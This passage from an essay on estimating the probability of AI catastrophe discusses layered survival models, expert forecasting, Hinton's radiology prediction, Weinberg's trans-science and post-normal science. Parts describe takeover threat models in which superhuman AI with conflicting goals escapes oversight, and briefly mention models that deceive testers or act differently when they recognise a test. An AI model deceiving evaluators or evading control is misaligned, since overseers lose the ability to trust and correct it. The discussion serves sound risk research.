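The 17.6% from the example numbers above and the moderate optimist's 6.25% are estimates of different things, so one person could consistently accept both. Bengio's formula covers systems that arrive within ten years, assumes that regulation stays as it is, and counts severe damage to democracy and human rights as a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, treat a ban as one of the ways to survive, and count only extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to control their own lives. Neither breakdown exactly estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, so anyone using them for that purpose would have to adjust the estimates first.

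The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that the two methods also tend to err in opposite directions. People who list ways for a disaster to happen will probably miss some, so their total is a lower bound on the risk. For the same reason, listing ways to survive gives an upper bound. Dung's example of a missed survival story is a world with many superhuman systems, all with goals that conflict with ours, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He suggests using both methods. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

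This check is useful provided both estimates concern the same outcome over the same period. Also, the totals are bounds only if the probabilities used in them are right. An exaggerated estimate for one route to disaster could easily outweigh the forgotten routes.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. They say it would be strange if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on the list. The method works for parties because people have seen friends miss them many times and know the usual reasons, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive the arrival of superhuman AI or fail to.

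### Why experts on every part may not know the whole

Suppose an AI researcher gives a 60% chance that companies will build superhuman AI by 2040, and a political scientist gives a 60% chance that governments will have no effective controls on AI by then. Even if both estimates are right, the probability that both things happen could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. It is 60% if controls are missing in exactly the cases where companies succeed, perhaps because AI advances too fast for legislators to respond. It is 20% if the two happen together as rarely as possible, perhaps because the approach of superhuman AI frightens governments into acting. Multiplying the two figures gives 36%, which is correct only if neither event makes the other more or less likely. If a third event also has a 60% chance, the probability that all three happen could be as low as zero.

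The middle part of Bengio's formula makes an assumption of this kind by treating deliberate misuse and accidental misalignment as independent once superhuman AI exists. Without that assumption, the same example numbers allow the probability of at least one of them to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, which puts the total risk between 12% and 20%. This range is small compared with the uncertainty about D, but an expert on only misuse or only misalignment could not narrow it.

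Asking for conditional probabilities, as both breakdowns mostly do, solves the mathematical problem but makes the specialists' task harder. An expert on oversight has to estimate how likely oversight is to fail in a world where AI has become extremely powerful, no ban has held and alignment has failed. That world is probably worse for oversight than an average one, since systems in conflict with people would be harder to control, as Cappelen and colleagues recognise. The expert therefore needs some idea of why the earlier layers failed, which is a question for other fields. Interactional expertise in those fields would help, because someone who can talk fluently with political scientists can at least ask them how a ban would probably collapse.

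### Grossi's criticism of barriers in a line

Accident researchers call this kind of analysis a "Swiss cheese" model, because an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula that Cappelen and colleagues use, but objects to treating the layers as separate barriers, one behind another. Several measures against Covid were separate, since closing the border made no difference to whether people washed their hands, but the layers of protection against AI overlap much more.

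People will probably use AI to oversee AI, for example, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If every layer starts with an even chance of working, the risk is 6.25%. But if half of the probability of successful oversight comes from methods that need aligned AI, oversight has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, and the risk becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. Grossi also treats a ban as a crude form of oversight that is unavailable once a ban has failed. If there are three equally likely kinds of oversight and only one is left, the risk is about 10.4%.

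The particular numbers shouldn't be taken seriously, because they depend on dividing oversight into equal parts. Cappelen and colleagues could also reply that they asked for the probability that oversight would work after alignment has failed, so a careful person would already have allowed for the overlap. This is correct, but it doesn't remove the problem. An even chance seems like a natural starting point for someone who knows nothing about a layer, but Grossi shows that it may not be reasonable for someone who knows how the layers are related.

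Grossi's other main objection is that trying to strengthen one layer can weaken another. Suppose an accident frightens people into attempting a ban. AI research loses its funding, but powerful AI still arrives, more slowly and mostly through AI improving itself, and by then researchers' oversight methods are out of date. The attempted ban has made things worse, but the model shows only that it failed. Grossi suggests that something similar may have happened with nuclear power, where accidents led to cuts in research that might have produced safer reactors.

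Cappelen and colleagues describe an interaction in the other direction, in which a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and a later system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. A specialist in safety tools would count the saved city as a success, while a specialist in politics might see a missed opportunity for a ban. Each would be right about their own part, but whether the tool made humanity safer overall depends on how likely a ban would have been after the disaster and how much it would have helped. Neither specialist's training covers both of these questions.

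### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Enough time has passed to check a prediction about a smaller composite question. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic quotes him as adding that it might be ten.

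Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that ten years later, the United States had about 10% more radiologists but still too few. Their average salary had reached $571,000. The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic work from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on many things outside it.

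Deena Mousa's article *AI isn't replacing radiologists* covers some of these questions. In 2017, researchers released a model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and companies have since built models for hundreds of other diseases. But regulators set a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor, and insurers are reluctant to cover it. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Radiologists also do more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time reading scans and the rest on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching.

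The number of radiologists needed also depends on the demand for scans. If AI had taken over all the reading, and the other work had grown in proportion to the number of scans, hospitals would have needed 64% as many radiologist hours per scan. A 56% rise in scans would then have kept every radiologist busy. Imaging has grown that much before. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists could read scans much faster, and the use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. So even if Hinton had been completely right about the technology, he could have been wrong about how many radiologists to train.

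Hinton was also partly wrong about the technology. Most of the models that Mousa describes detect one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital. Some people think that capability is no longer the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes this claim and rejects it. So it is uncertain how much of Hinton's error was about his own field. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, by 2025 he accepted that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had expected change too soon, but he thought he had been right about the general direction.

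This case shows how an expert can move without noticing from a question they understand to one they understand much less, because the second seems to follow from the first. It is a single case, which people remember because the forecast was so confident and so wrong, and it doesn't show that AI researchers usually misjudge the effects of AI.

### Institutions and the pace of change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a general claim that fits the radiology case. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI improves. AI may find new drugs much faster, for instance, but clinical trials take years. The next question, in their view, is whether people can speed up trials without making them less safe.

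If Kapoor and colleagues are right, people who understand regulators, hospitals and companies should have more say in forecasts of AI's effects than they usually do. An AI researcher might predict when a system will be able to design drugs, but that is only the easier part of predicting when patients will benefit.

The claim is less convincing for catastrophes. A hospital needs permission to let software diagnose patients, but a criminal who uses AI to attack a power grid doesn't need anyone's approval. Slow institutions could increase the danger by delaying defences, which in Bengio's terms would lower P(D). Institutions also do less to slow down AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. Institutions may therefore set the pace for AI's effects on medicine but have much less influence on when AI outperforms the best human researchers. Telling these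 cases apart takes some knowledge of both the technology and the institutions.

### Who could be an expert on the whole

One candidate for answering such questions is a generalist who learns enough of every relevant field to combine their findings. Gans and two other economists tried this for radiology. They examined radiologists' daily work and concluded in their book *Prediction Machines* that people would still have five roles in medical imaging, including choosing which images to take and overruling the machine. Gans is pleased with how the prediction turned out. Their prediction was better than Hinton's advice, but it was also safer, because the book left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles.

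The advantage of a generalist is that one person can keep all the assumptions consistent and notice when one step affects another. The main drawback is how much that person has to learn. Harry Collins spent about ten years becoming fluent in gravitational-wave physics, and Karnofsky's list of fields relevant to transformative AI runs from neuroscience to economic history. Small errors also compound. If a generalist multiplies the failure probabilities of four layers and each estimate is 20% too high, the result is about twice what it should be.

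Generalists can also apply a lesson too broadly. Gans takes radiologists' success as evidence, though not proof, that AI won't displace people in other jobs. But radiologists have legal protections that most workers lack, and Mousa notes that machines already make 94% of the decisions about removing content on Facebook.

Generalists could earn more trust by making forecasts on questions whose answers will be known within a few years, such as how many radiologists American hospitals will employ in 2030, or how many AI-designed drugs regulators will have approved by then. These questions combine technology, law and economics, as bigger questions do. A good record on them would be evidence that generalists can combine fields, but not that they can estimate the risk of catastrophes.

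A structured panel shares the work among many people instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, had more than 100 contributors. According to Bengio and colleagues, a team of over 30 people wrote the report, and outside specialists reviewed early drafts of the material in their own subjects. A combined draft then went for review to nominees of governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers decided which comments to accept, and the chair had final responsibility.

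This is a good way to avoid mistakes like Hinton's, because somebody who knows about hospitals can object to a claim about them before it is published. It is harder to say who ends up knowing the answer to a composite question. The report has separate sections on cyberattacks, biological risks, loss of control and other risks, and the links between them could easily get less attention than the risks themselves. It also carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or any other individual. The panel as a whole may have expertise that no member has, much as Eyal's network account would suggest, but only if some part of the process is responsible for combining what the members know.

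A panel that gives probabilities has to decide who estimates what. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and one panellist gives each step a 90% chance while another gives each 10%. If the panel averages the estimates for each step and then multiplies the averages, it gets 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If each panellist multiplies first, they get 81% and 1%, which average 41%. The second method, which Bengio recommends, takes into account that people who worry about one step tend to worry about the other, as participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament did with different dangers. But it requires every panellist to estimate every step, including those outside their field. Asking specialists only about their own steps produces better-informed estimates but loses the information about how one person's estimates for different steps are related.

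The remaining answer is that nobody can be an expert on the whole. Grossi argues for this on the grounds that there may be ways of surviving that no one has thought of. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that one could add a layer for "other survival stories". Giving this layer an even chance of working would halve the moderate optimist's risk, from 6.25% to about 3.1%. But if it contained four separate stories, each with an even chance, the risk would be about 0.4%. Since we have no idea how many such stories there are, Grossi thinks we cannot put a sensible number on the extra layer, or therefore on the total.

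The argument seems to prove too much, because nearly every forecast leaves out possibilities that nobody has thought of. People who forecast elections can't list every scandal that might break, but they can check how often surprises changed past results and widen their estimates to match. The catastrophe question is different because it lacks past cases, so Grossi's conclusion is plausible for that question but not for composite questions in general. Radiology had plenty of relevant history, including what happened when hospitals went digital, and someone who studied it in 2016 could have given better advice than Hinton did.

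Even for the catastrophe question, people can be experts on how the parts fit together without being experts on the answer. They can say which assumptions an estimate depends on, which steps are likely to fail together, and when someone's opinions are inconsistent. For example, if someone gives each of the four layers an independent 50% chance of failing but puts the risk of destruction at 1%, an expert can point out the mistake without waiting until 2100.

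## Questions that can be put to science but not answered by it

Science may have no way to determine the probability of an AI catastrophe, however well specialists combine what they know. Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought governments often asked scientists questions like this. In *Science and trans-science*, Weinberg (1972) called them trans-scientific, meaning questions of fact that people can state in scientific language but scientists can't answer. He wanted to know what scientists should do when politicians expect a scientific answer and there isn't one.

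### Three reasons why scientists can't answer a question

Science cannot answer some questions because the experiments needed would be too large to carry out. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems should raise the rate by 0.5%. This mattered because American regulations then allowed people living near nuclear plants an average of up to 170 millirems a year. Weinberg reported that detecting a 0.5% rise would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60% confidence.

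The number is so large because halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of mice needed to detect it. An effect thirty times larger needs about 900 times fewer mice, so Weinberg's figure for a dose thirty times higher is only about 10 million. No experiment of any size can prove that a small dose does no harm at all. Researchers can extrapolate from high doses instead of testing low ones, but the result then depends on the shape of the dose-response curve. Some indirect evidence suggested that the effect depends on the square of the dose, in which case 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate by only 0.0025%.

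The probability of a catastrophic reactor accident is also too expensive to measure directly. Engineers estimate it by tracing what would happen if each component failed, using test data on how often many of the components fail. The result might be one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor can fail. Checking the estimate directly would mean running, say, 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even then the answer would be rough, because if the true rate were one in ten million, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no accident.

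Experience can refute a very low estimate of risk much more easily than it can confirm one. The world's reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years. If the risk of a catastrophic accident were Weinberg's one in ten million per reactor-year, the chance of having one in that time would be 0.2%, yet there have been two, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. This isn't a clean test, because reactor designs differ and Weinberg's figure was only an illustration, but the two accidents are hard to reconcile with that figure. Similarly, a serious AI accident would count heavily against the lowest estimates of AI risk, but ten years without one would do little to show that the risk was one in a million.

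Weinberg thought large engineering projects were also partly trans-scientific, because nobody can fully test them before use. Engineers can build a full-scale prototype of a jet engine and correct its faults, but they can't do this for the Aswan Dam, so they rely on judgement and usually build in more strength than they expect to need. An AI model is more like the jet engine, since developers can test the finished model before release. The question about safety methods is more like the dam, because the only full test is to use the method on a system more capable than people, when a failure could already be disastrous. Dam engineers know how to add a margin of strength, but nobody knows how to measure the margin a safety method needs.

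Weinberg thought the difficulty in the social sciences is that people, unlike hydrogen atoms, vary too much. Social scientists can at best predict how large groups behave on average, but governments often need to know what one person will do. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had to estimate how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would behave. Similarly, a few people at a company or in a government might decide whether to switch on a dangerous AI system.

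Finally, some questions are about values, such as whether pure research deserves more money than applied research. These don't fit Weinberg's definition well, because they aren't questions of fact. Eyal (2019), in *Trans-science as a vocation*, sets them aside and notes that Weinberg left them out of a shorter version of his paper, published the same year as the original. Eyal is more interested in the questions of fact, which politicians will inevitably ask and experts do answer, using judgement to make up for incomplete data. That judgement includes choices about values, such as what level of risk is acceptable, so in practice experts can't keep the two kinds of question entirely separate.

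### Unanswerable in principle or only for now

Weinberg's paper appeared in the journal *Minerva*, which also printed a letter about it titled *Science and Trans-Science*. The letter's writer found the idea useful but objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that are inherently unanswerable by the methods of science with questions that are unanswerable only because scientists don't yet know enough.

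The objection seems right, and one of Weinberg's own remarks supports it. He supposed that, before large computers, many problems in social science had needed more labour than anyone could supply. The problem with the mice may be similar. Biologists who understood exactly how radiation damages genes, and how cells repair them, might work out the effect of a small dose without counting mutations in billions of animals.

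The distinction affects what people should do about AI. If a question is unanswerable only for now, it makes sense to fund research and perhaps to wait for the results. Whether training tends to produce systems with dangerous goals seems to be a question of this kind, since a good theory of training could answer it. What a particular president would do in a crisis in 2045 is a different kind of question, because no research today could reveal it. The probability of a catastrophe by 2100 depends on the answers to both, so research could narrow the range of reasonable estimates but not produce a scientific figure.

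### What science can settle about an AI catastrophe

Weinberg illustrated the boundary between science and trans-science with the safety rods that shut down a reactor. It is a scientific matter, and undisputed, that if every rod in a boiling water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, there would be a catastrophe unless the operators had taken further precautions. Whether all the rods can ever fail at once is trans-scientific. Everyone who had studied this agreed that the probability was extremely small, but experts disagreed about whether such a failure was credible.

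The parts of the catastrophe question can be sorted in the same way:

| Part of the question | Can scientists answer it? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Could a given model break into a given computer system with its safeguards off? | Yes | They can copy the system and let the model try |
| How often will a given model do something dangerous in ordinary use? | Partly | Tests are cheap but may not resemble ordinary use |
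| Will training produce very capable systems whose goals conflict with ours? | Not yet | No tested theory covers this, though one might in future |
| Could every safeguard on such a system fail at once? | No | Nobody can list all the ways this could happen |
| Will a particular government stop a dangerous project? | No | It depends on a few people's decisions |
| How low must the risk be before companies may go ahead? | No | It is a question of values |

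Cost is less of an obstacle for AI than it was for the mice, because a computer can run the tests automatically. If a model completes 3 million tests without a dangerous failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million such tests. It is harder to know whether the tests are like ordinary use, because users will put the model in situations that no tester thought of, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during one.

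AI also differs from the reactor in that part of the "what if" question may be trans-scientific. Physicists can say what happens in a reactor when the rods fail. But no established theory or experiment settles what would happen if an AI system far more capable than people had goals that conflict with ours and escaped every control. Many people would expect a catastrophe, and they may well be right, but they are relying on an argument.

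### Kapoor and Narayanan on extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reached a similar conclusion about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, though they didn't use Weinberg's term. They don't object to estimating it as an academic exercise. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to those people, and they see only three ways to do so.

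The inductive way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate depends on which drivers they count as similar, but it might vary by only 20% or so. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Kapoor and Narayanan object that we can't infer from any of these cases whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

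The deductive way is to calculate the probability from a theory, as scientists do for asteroids. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would need to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Kapoor and Narayanan find this much less reliable than the asteroid model, and even a correct estimate would not give the probability that people would lose control.

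That leaves subjective probabilities, which Kapoor and Narayanan call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates close to zero. When Kapoor and Narayanan read the forecasters' reasons, they mostly found speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster.

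Kapoor and Narayanan argue that you can't tell from a forecaster's record whether they exaggerate very small risks. This is their reply to the suggestion that a forecaster with a good enough record might not need to give reasons. They imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score on a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

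These numbers are so high partly because the two forecasters are predicting different events, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, roughly 1,000 events with probabilities below 1% would be enough to tell them apart using the Brier score. A simpler check is to see whether any of the predicted events happen. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events and none of them happens, the estimates are almost certainly too high, because accurate ones would produce that result less than 1% of the time. People can therefore find out who exaggerates small risks, provided there are many small risks to forecast. Kapoor and Narayanan have a stronger argument when they say that skill at predicting other events, even rare ones, may not carry over to predicting human extinction.

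They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who worry about it are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters. They deliberately leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low. They think that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict AI, and that governments should choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible.

### Replies to Kapoor and Narayanan

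A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Kapoor and Narayanan say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of this. They promised to argue for it in a later essay. The reader also thought that a good policy should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

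Another reader pointed out that the probability of a catastrophe depends on what people do to prevent it. An estimate for asteroids can start from the chance of an impact if nobody tries to divert the asteroid. There is no such clear starting point for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. A single probability of catastrophe is therefore not much help to a minister considering a restriction. The minister needs to know how much the restriction would change the probability, which is at least as hard to estimate.

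In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works at Metaculus, argues that probabilities are clearer than words like "unlikely", which people interpret in very different ways. Probabilities also show how opinion is changing. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised this to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while the press was still divided, and the invasion began on 24 February. The forecast was useful even though the event was unusual, but forecasters could learn from many earlier wars, and they have no extinctions caused by AI to learn from.

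Numbers also make inconsistencies easier to find. In one of Hickman's examples, someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. The inconsistency is probably a slip, since Hickman calls the increase tenfold when it is a thousandfold. But nobody could have noticed it if the person had only said that the risk was tiny and might become small. An estimate can therefore help people check someone's reasoning even if it is too unreliable to act on.

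In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that people who want to dismiss a risk of extinction need an extremely strong case, because the harm would be so great if they were wrong. The history of the space shuttle gives some support to his view that rough expert judgements are worth using. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while its engineers estimated about one in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 flights ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer. However, they had experience of the shuttle that nobody has of superhuman AI.

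Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude guide to the most risk that people should accept from AI. It has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights. Airlines can measure such a low rate because there are more than 30 million flights a year. But Weinberg thought nobody could measure a rate of one in 10 million for reactors, and it would be even harder to measure for AI. If companies had to prove they met this standard, they could never go ahead, even if their systems were safe.

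The two sides disagree mostly about which mistake would be worse. Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about governments restricting freedom without good evidence, while Price worries more about ignoring a disaster. That is partly a question of values, so better forecasts wouldn't settle it. They would still matter, because hardly anyone would apply the same policy to a risk of one in a billion as to one in ten. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that no particular estimate of the risk has a scientific basis, but that isn't a reason to treat the risk as zero.

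### What scientists still owe the public

Weinberg thought that scientists who can't answer a question still have an important duty to say where science ends and trans-science begins. They often avoid doing so. When John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin had a bitter dispute with most other nuclear scientists over low doses of radiation, neither side was quite willing to say that the question was unanswerable. In AI, this duty would require a researcher who has shown that a model can deceive its testers to report that result as science and to label any estimate of extinction risk as a personal judgement.

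The boundary between questions that science can and can't answer isn't always obvious, and people have reasons to move it. *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science* (Jasanoff, 1987) examines disputes over regulating cancer-causing substances, and argues that the parties used terms like "trans-science" to claim the right to interpret the evidence for themselves. An AI company might say that nobody can know whether its next model is dangerous, even though testing could partly answer the question. A campaigner might present a guess about extinction as a scientific finding. Scientists who think a question is unanswerable therefore need to explain why, so that others can challenge them.

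For trans-scientific questions, Weinberg favoured adversary hearings, in which people with opposing views argue before a board that has the power to decide. In the United States, a company had to go through such a hearing before it could build a nuclear reactor. Witnesses face cross-examination, so they find it harder to exaggerate than politicians do. Weinberg didn't want boards to settle scientific questions, because lawyers are poor judges of scientific competence. But when the evidence runs out, witnesses' honesty about what they don't know matters at least as much as their competence. *Policy Making in the Post-Truth World* (Rayner and Sarewitz, 2021) gives another reason to test advisers in a similar way, which is that people can judge a river pilot or a surgeon by results but can rarely judge policy advisers this way.

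Weinberg proposed answering as much as possible by scientific means before holding a hearing, and gave supersonic airliners as an example. Scientists already agreed that more sunlight causes more skin cancer, so that question needed no hearing. It was less clear how much the aircraft's exhaust would damage the ozone layer, and a hearing could help show what was known. Whether to build the aircraft was a political decision, because it depended on what else people wanted to spend the money on.

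A hearing on a new AI model could follow the same order. Engineers would first report what the model can do and which attacks its safeguards have withstood. Opposing witnesses would then argue whether all the safeguards might fail together, and elected politicians would decide how much risk to accept. The hearing would produce a decision and a public record of what each side admitted it didn't know, but not a reliable probability of failure.

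The lawyer Harold Green raised the main objection to hearings, arguing that the public's representatives usually know less than the company applying for a licence. Weinberg replied that the regulator's own staff examined every reactor application thoroughly before the hearing. The objection is stronger for AI, because companies hold much of the best evidence and may keep it secret. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A fair hearing would need a board whose staff could see such material.

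Weinberg also noticed that public discussion made unlikely accidents seem more plausible, and that American reactors had accumulated one safety system after another as a result. But he thought the debate had done more good than harm. In the Soviet Union, where the public had no automatic right to join such debates, engineers had until shortly before he wrote built pressurised water reactors without a containment shell. He concluded that citizens of a democracy must be free to take part, an idea that later writers developed into the "extended peer community".

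### Making the question easier to answer

People can sometimes avoid a trans-scientific question by changing the technology. The dispute over 170 millirems became much less important once engineers could build reactors that gave off a hundredth of that amount or less. Nobody had found out what 170 millirems does to people, but the new dose was so close to zero that scientists could more easily agree it was safe. Weinberg added that people would also worry less about radiation if doctors could immunise them against cancer.

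AI developers can similarly make safety depend on things they can check. It is hard to find out whether a model would ever help someone make a biological weapon, but easier to find out whether it has the information to do so. A developer could therefore leave the relevant material out of its training and then test whether the model can produce it. A company can also limit the ways a model could cause harm by running it on computers with no outside connection, which security experts can inspect.

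This approach has a limit that didn't apply to reactors. Radioactive emissions are waste, so engineers could cut them by 99% and still produce as much electricity. The abilities that might make an advanced AI system dangerous, such as planning, persuading people and writing software, are largely the ones its developers want to sell. A developer who removed 99% of them would have a system much easier to declare safe, but few people would pay for it, and a competitor might build the more capable one.

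## Post-normal science and the extended peer community

Weinberg thought citizens must be free to join debates about questions that science can't answer. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz went further and argued that outsiders can improve the scientific advice itself. Their 1993 paper, *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, describes problems where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They call research on such problems post-normal, in contrast to Thomas Kuhn's normal science, where researchers solve puzzles within a framework they all accept.

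Funtowicz and Ravetz give rising sea levels as an example. Nobody knew exactly how emissions would change the climate, or how far the sea would rise as a result, but coastal cities had to start planning decades ahead. Funtowicz and Ravetz want more people involved because they think advice on such problems will be worse otherwise, not just because democracy is good in general.

Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, argues that the four conditions describe AI very accurately. The catastrophe question clearly meets the first three. It is less clear that decisions are urgent, because that depends on how soon AI will become much more capable, which is one of the uncertain facts. People who expect AI to outperform the best human researchers next year may see the problem as post-normal, while people who expect this in 2070 may not.

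### Uncertainty and stakes

Funtowicz and Ravetz place problems on a diagram with two axes. One is uncertainty about the whole situation, not just about a single fact. The other is what is at stake, including the costs, benefits and values of everyone affected. The diagram has three zones, which spread out from the corner where both are low:

- In applied science, uncertainty and stakes are both low, and researchers can rely on standard techniques.
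- In professional consultancy, at least one of them is higher, so people such as surgeons and engineers have to use their judgement. Competent professionals may disagree. Two safety engineers, for instance, probably won't reach the same conclusions about a complex plant.
- In post-normal science, at least one of them is very high.

The outer zones include the inner ones, so people working on a post-normal problem still need ordinary measurements. Funtowicz and Ravetz saw Weinberg's trans-science as a forerunner, but thought most of the problems he described differed from applied science only in scale or technical feasibility.

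The four test questions would fall roughly as follows:

| | Uncertainty | Stakes | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | Low to moderate | Usually low | Applied science for the test, consultancy for the forecast |
| Researcher question | High | High | Post-normal science |
| Catastrophe question | Very high | Extremely high | Post-normal science |
| Safety-method question | Moderate for today's models, high for more capable ones | High if people rely on the method | Post-normal science |

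A question can move between zones. If governments banned models that scored above a certain level on a benchmark, forecasts of the score would matter a great deal, although the test would be the same. Secrecy can also move a question outwards. Funtowicz and Ravetz note that a scientifically simple problem becomes more complicated when a company owns the results and others demand to see them. This could easily happen with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

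Collins and Evans report two objections from the sociologist Steven Yearley. First, cosmology is very uncertain but affects hardly anyone's interests, so it is unclear why it would need outside reviewers. Second, people can disagree about where a problem belongs on the diagram, and the diagram gives no way to settle this. For example, a company might call its safety tests routine while its critics call them post-normal.

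The diagram also puts three of the four test questions in the same zone, although they differ in important ways. Collins and Evans suggest a finer division. Specialists will probably settle some disputed questions eventually. Other questions are about unique historical trends, which may never be predictable. The hardest questions are about trends that depend on how people respond to them. The catastrophe question is one of these, because a frightening forecast might lead people to prevent the catastrophe.

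### Quality instead of truth

Funtowicz and Ravetz would judge scientific advice by its quality when nobody can establish the truth in time. By quality they mean roughly how well the advice suits its purpose and how well the advisers have handled the uncertainty. Funtowicz and Ravetz call truth as the goal of science "a distraction" in these circumstances, in a passage quoted by Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli (2017).

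Quality depends on the process, the product, the person and the purpose. In pure research, specialists mainly check the process by reading each other's papers. People who use applied science can judge the product, and a professional's clients also judge the person. When the people affected want different things, someone also has to ask what the research is for. The group that checks quality therefore grows from one zone to the next.

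Funtowicz and Ravetz also designed a notation, called NUSAP, for showing the quality of a number. Funtowicz explains its five parts. The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk from AI, from the 2022 tournament, might look like this:

- Numeral: 0.38.
- Unit: percentage chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, as judged in 2022.
- Spread: very wide, among superforecasters as well as AI experts.
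- Assessment: speculative.
- Pedigree: personal judgements after months of discussion, with no tested theory or past cases behind them.

Someone who saw all five entries would be less likely to mistake 0.38% for a measurement. A benchmark score would have very different entries, because its pedigree is a test that other people can repeat.

Quality is a useful standard for the catastrophe question because people can judge whether an estimate has a good pedigree long before they can find out whether it is accurate. But quality can't replace truth entirely, since people want good methods partly because those methods tend to give true answers.

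### What the sheep farmers knew

An extended peer community consists of everyone with a stake in an issue who is willing to discuss it. It may include local residents, journalists, lawyers and campaigners as well as specialists. Funtowicz and Ravetz think that people whose lives depend on a problem notice its symptoms sooner and examine official reassurances more carefully. These people may also have "extended facts", such as anecdotes, informal surveys and leaked documents. Lyme disease, for instance, was discovered after local people noticed a pattern in vague symptoms.

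The best-known case is that of the Cumbrian sheep farmers. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* describes how scientists first said that fallout from Chernobyl would have no effect in Cumbria. On 20 June 1986 the government banned the sale and movement of sheep in the area, but scientists expected the ban to last only three weeks. Lambs lose about half the caesium in their bodies every 12 days, so this forecast would have been reasonable if the lambs had stopped taking in more.

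The scientists based their model on studies of clay soils, which bind caesium. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so grass took it up through its roots and the lambs went on eating the contaminated grass. The three-week ban became indefinite. At one point it covered more than 4,000 British farms, and about 150 in Cumbria were still under restriction when Wynne wrote about it years later.

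The farmers noticed several things that the scientists had missed:

- Scientists advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer. The farmers knew there was so little of it that the sheep would strip it within days.
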